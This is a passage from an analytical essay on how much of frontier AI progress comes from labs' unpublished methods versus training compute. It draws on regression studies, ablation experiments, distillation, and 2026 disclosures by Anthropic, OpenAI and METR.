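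LoRA's precursors were public by the end of 2020, and OpenAI would have faced the same costs as Microsoft if it had wanted to give each customer a separate version of GPT-3. OpenAI therefore had the necessary ideas and a commercial reason to combine them.

The case is weaker for rotary embeddings. Google had worked on relative positions since 2018 and had good reason to want a scheme that kept the ordinary dot product, which Li considers RoPE's main advantage. But it published none in the three years before Su's post.

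MLA is similar. Nothing in Google's published work on sharing keys and values among heads suggests that Google was about to compress them into a short learned vector. That work gives less reason to expect a quick discovery than the precursors in the other five cases do.

A technique can be valuable because it arrives early, even if the lab would eventually have found it. If Google had needed two more years to find rotary embeddings, it would probably have trained PaLM and its next models with relative positions. Google would then have missed a 10–20% gain in training speed during that time, if EleutherAI's estimate from a much smaller model holds at that scale.

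## How much leading labs know that is not published

A leading lab can know a great deal that outsiders don't, even if it lacks some of the ideas they publish. Outsiders can't list a lab's unpublished methods, so researchers have looked for the effects of those methods. If a company's models are much better than their training computation would predict, the company may know something that others don't.

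### Comparing models by training computation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they had a figure for training computation and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

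where $y_i$ is model i's score, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training computation in FLOPs. The left side converts the score to log-odds, so that 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes about 2. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in one of three periods, and measures progress shared by the whole field. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for all of one developer's models, and is the study's measure of "secret sauce". Whatever is left over, $\varepsilon_i$, belongs to the individual model.

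These effects can be converted into amounts of computation. Ten times as much computation raised the log-odds by 0.789. At equal computation, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than those from the first. Shared progress was therefore worth

$$10^{0.692/0.789}\approx7.5$$

times as much computation.

At the frontier, computation mattered far more than this. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

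| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

By this method, computation accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These figures are the basis for the study's main conclusion, that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

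Developers' own methods made more difference to smaller models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. In the regression, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. But efficiency varied 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' models, even after allowing for the developer and the release period. Companies evidently don't get the same benefit from their valuable knowledge in every model.

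### What the regression can't separate

The developer effect includes much more than secret algorithms. Mertens and colleagues mention high-quality data, good engineering and training on the outputs of a stronger model. A published method that only one company uses would also count. But if several labs privately discovered the same method, part of its benefit would appear as shared progress.

The computation term can also include the effects of techniques. FlashAttention lets a lab carry out more training operations with the same chips, but the equation counts operations, so the lab appears only to have scaled up. A technique that helps large models more than small ones also makes computation look more valuable.

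The estimates are also least certain for the labs that matter most here. OpenAI's coefficient of 0.805 implies that it was about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is 0.692, so a rough 95% range runs from one-fifth to about 550 times as efficient. Anthropic's estimate is similarly uncertain. In a separate regression on 61 large models from major developers, the coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 4 times as efficient as DeepSeek, and Anthropic about 2.4 times. These leads are more plausible, but the estimates come from few models and depend on guesses about the models' training computation.

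Leading labs rarely disclose how much computation they use, so for large closed models the study relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Its figures imply about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOPs for GPT-4.5. If the true amount were a tenth of that, with the rest of the equation unchanged, the gain in log-odds explained by computation would be 0.8 smaller, and OpenAI's methods or something else about the model would have to explain the difference. The −1.3 in the table is consistent with an overestimate, but GPT-4.5 may simply have been an inefficient model.

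Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's figures, and scale still dominated. But excluding those figures removed large closed models from the data, so the repeat is a weak test of what their developers know. The main analysis also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

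### Which published techniques mattered most

Another MIT group, which also included Thompson, tested known techniques directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how many times less computation a model needs to reach the same loss with a technique than without it. They ran ablations, which change one component at a time, on the activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer.

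Most of these changes, including rotary embeddings, reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including one for replacing the LSTM (an older kind of network) with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but when the researchers made all the changes together, the gain was only a factor of 7.9.

Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out whether larger models gained more, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and fitted

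$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is the computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one with older parts, so the improvements since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. For the LSTM it was only 0.067. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and the researchers estimated it at 77-fold by the computation levels of 2017.

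The Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and training data also matters more at larger scales. Compared with OpenAI's earlier rule, it calls for smaller models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, their figure for 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table use logarithms:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
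|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other techniques counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The broad pattern is more reliable than the numbers. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. When the researchers changed the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with better settings.

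People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, so the Chinchilla figure gives some idea of how much an unpublished finding can help a lab. At that scale, a lab that knew the rule could match a rival that used 3.7 times as much computation, provided the rival followed the older rule. Gundlach and colleagues caution that it is unclear which rule many developers used.

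### What this means for the six techniques

These experiments tested only one of the six techniques, rotary embeddings. The small gain is consistent with EleutherAI's estimate of 10–30% faster training. It suggests that without rotary embeddings, leading labs would have built slightly less efficient models but could easily have made up the difference with more chips.

The results can't be applied to the other five techniques. Gundlach and colleagues measured the number of operations, and FlashAttention saves time without reducing that number. LoRA, DPO and GRPO are used mainly after pre-training. Multi-head latent attention appeared in 2024, after the study's cut-off, and its main benefit is a smaller cache. A technique can be worth a lot to a company that serves millions of users even if it doesn't reduce the loss.

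Tests on small models can also miss valuable techniques. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A university group that saw only the smaller gain might reasonably drop the idea, while a leading lab that tested it at scale would keep it. Labs' private knowledge may therefore include which published ideas work in large models.

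Gundlach and colleagues also could not test what labs have kept secret. They did no experiments on training data, where companies can make large gains without publishing, and instead took rough estimates from other papers. One of these, *DataComp-LM* (2024), found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. But a lab's private dataset could be better than any of them. Small private improvements can also add up. Ten techniques that each made training 1.2 times as efficient, a size Amodei described in 2025 as common, would together make it about 6 times as efficient if their gains didn't overlap.

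### How long a secret lasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that methods the labs no longer published would become their main advantage over competitors. On this view, the important ideas from 2021 to 2023 were public mostly because labs had not yet learned to guard them. DeepSeek's progress is some evidence against this argument. It published multi-head latent attention and GRPO in 2024, and soon afterwards released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's.

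Epoch AI argues that ideas pass in both directions between developers with a lot of computing power and those with much less. Researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from whatever is public. Developers with more computing power can copy too, most easily when a smaller developer releases its model and describes how it works. Copying therefore doesn't by itself help those with less computing power catch up. Epoch AI also points out that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not have to do if they could learn everything they needed from others.

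Some major secrets don't seem to last long. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is weak evidence, but it fits with a statement by OpenAI's Mark Chen that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

Buck Shlegeris inferred from how closely open-weight models trail closed ones that labs have few secrets. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, weakens this inference because it copies some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how they were produced. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient, so open developers could stay close even if the leading labs had substantially better private methods.

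But distillation probably can't fully explain how open models keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese and open developers typically have about a tenth of the leading labs' computing power, and found in April 2026 that open models' lag had stayed roughly constant. If the leading labs also had a rapidly growing lead in methods, the lag should have grown too, unless distillation was improving just as fast.

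### What the labs disclosed in late 2026

More recent statements from the labs give unpublished methods a larger role. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan can see the company's real training data and costs. He still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it to find and test better methods.

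Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. According to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used far less. The limit is about a fortieth of what Mertens and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from early 2025. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the limit.

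If outsiders also overestimated the computation used for earlier closed models, Mertens and colleagues overestimated how much scale contributed and underestimated the labs' methods. A model's score depends on computation multiplied by efficiency, so for a given score, doubling the estimate of one halves the estimate of the other. But Kaplan's disclosure covers only Anthropic's models, and OpenAI may have used an enormous amount of computation for GPT-4.5.

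Timing also explains some of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues' data stop in March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues considered innovations only up to 2023, so both studies largely missed the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

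Progress in pre-training has sped up as well. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures alone can't show how much of the change came from better methods, better data or more computation. Progress on OpenAI's code may also differ from progress on other text.

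The most direct evidence that a lab holds valuable secrets is Anthropic's redaction of a METR report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. METR had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

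Anthropic evidently believes its competitors don't know everything it knows. The redacted passages could have described better algorithms, but they could also have covered experimental results, plans for future models or ways of using AI in research. Even learning which approach had worked could save a competitor months. A company also has reason to redact too much, because it could lose a lead by leaving in one sensitive detail, while an unnecessary deletion does it little harm.

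METR concluded that most of the continuing speed-up probably came from AI doing more of the research. If so, the stock of unpublished methods may be growing much faster than it used to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capability depends on computation multiplied by the efficiency of a lab's methods. If efficiency used to account for a share s of progress (on a logarithmic scale), and computation keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling overall progress requires efficiency to improve

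$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if s is one-half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's rough estimate of 2.5 to 3.

A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have started to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. A blogger called nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A delay of that length is compatible with the rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic result in two weeks, because making a method work at full scale takes much longer. If this explanation is right, the speed-up came largely from something both companies now know how to do.

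### Fewer papers to count

Labs' growing secrecy makes it hard to choose between these explanations. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former employees, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google's researchers had published a precursor or an alternative to each of the six techniques, so the stricter rules remove an important source of evidence about what leading labs already knew.

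A six-month delay can also reverse the apparent order of discovery. Google's SLiC-HF and Stanford's DPO both came out in May 2023. If Google had delayed its paper by six months, it would have looked like a late response to the Stanford work. Studies that rely on publication dates will therefore tend to credit outsiders with ideas that a lab had first. If a lab delays its most valuable papers and releases the rest, its published work will also look less important than its research is.

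The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, like Barnett's catalogue, leave out every unpublished method. The regression by Mertens and colleagues can be run without knowing which methods a lab used, but it requires knowing how much computation went into each model. Labs could therefore make such regression estimates much more accurate by publishing the training computation of their older models, without revealing any methods.

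The leading labs have recently become somewhat more open about results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying the company hesitated before publishing its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki decided that shared safety standards were more important, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve two weeks later. These curves show how fast the two companies are improving, but not which methods they use or where they learned them.
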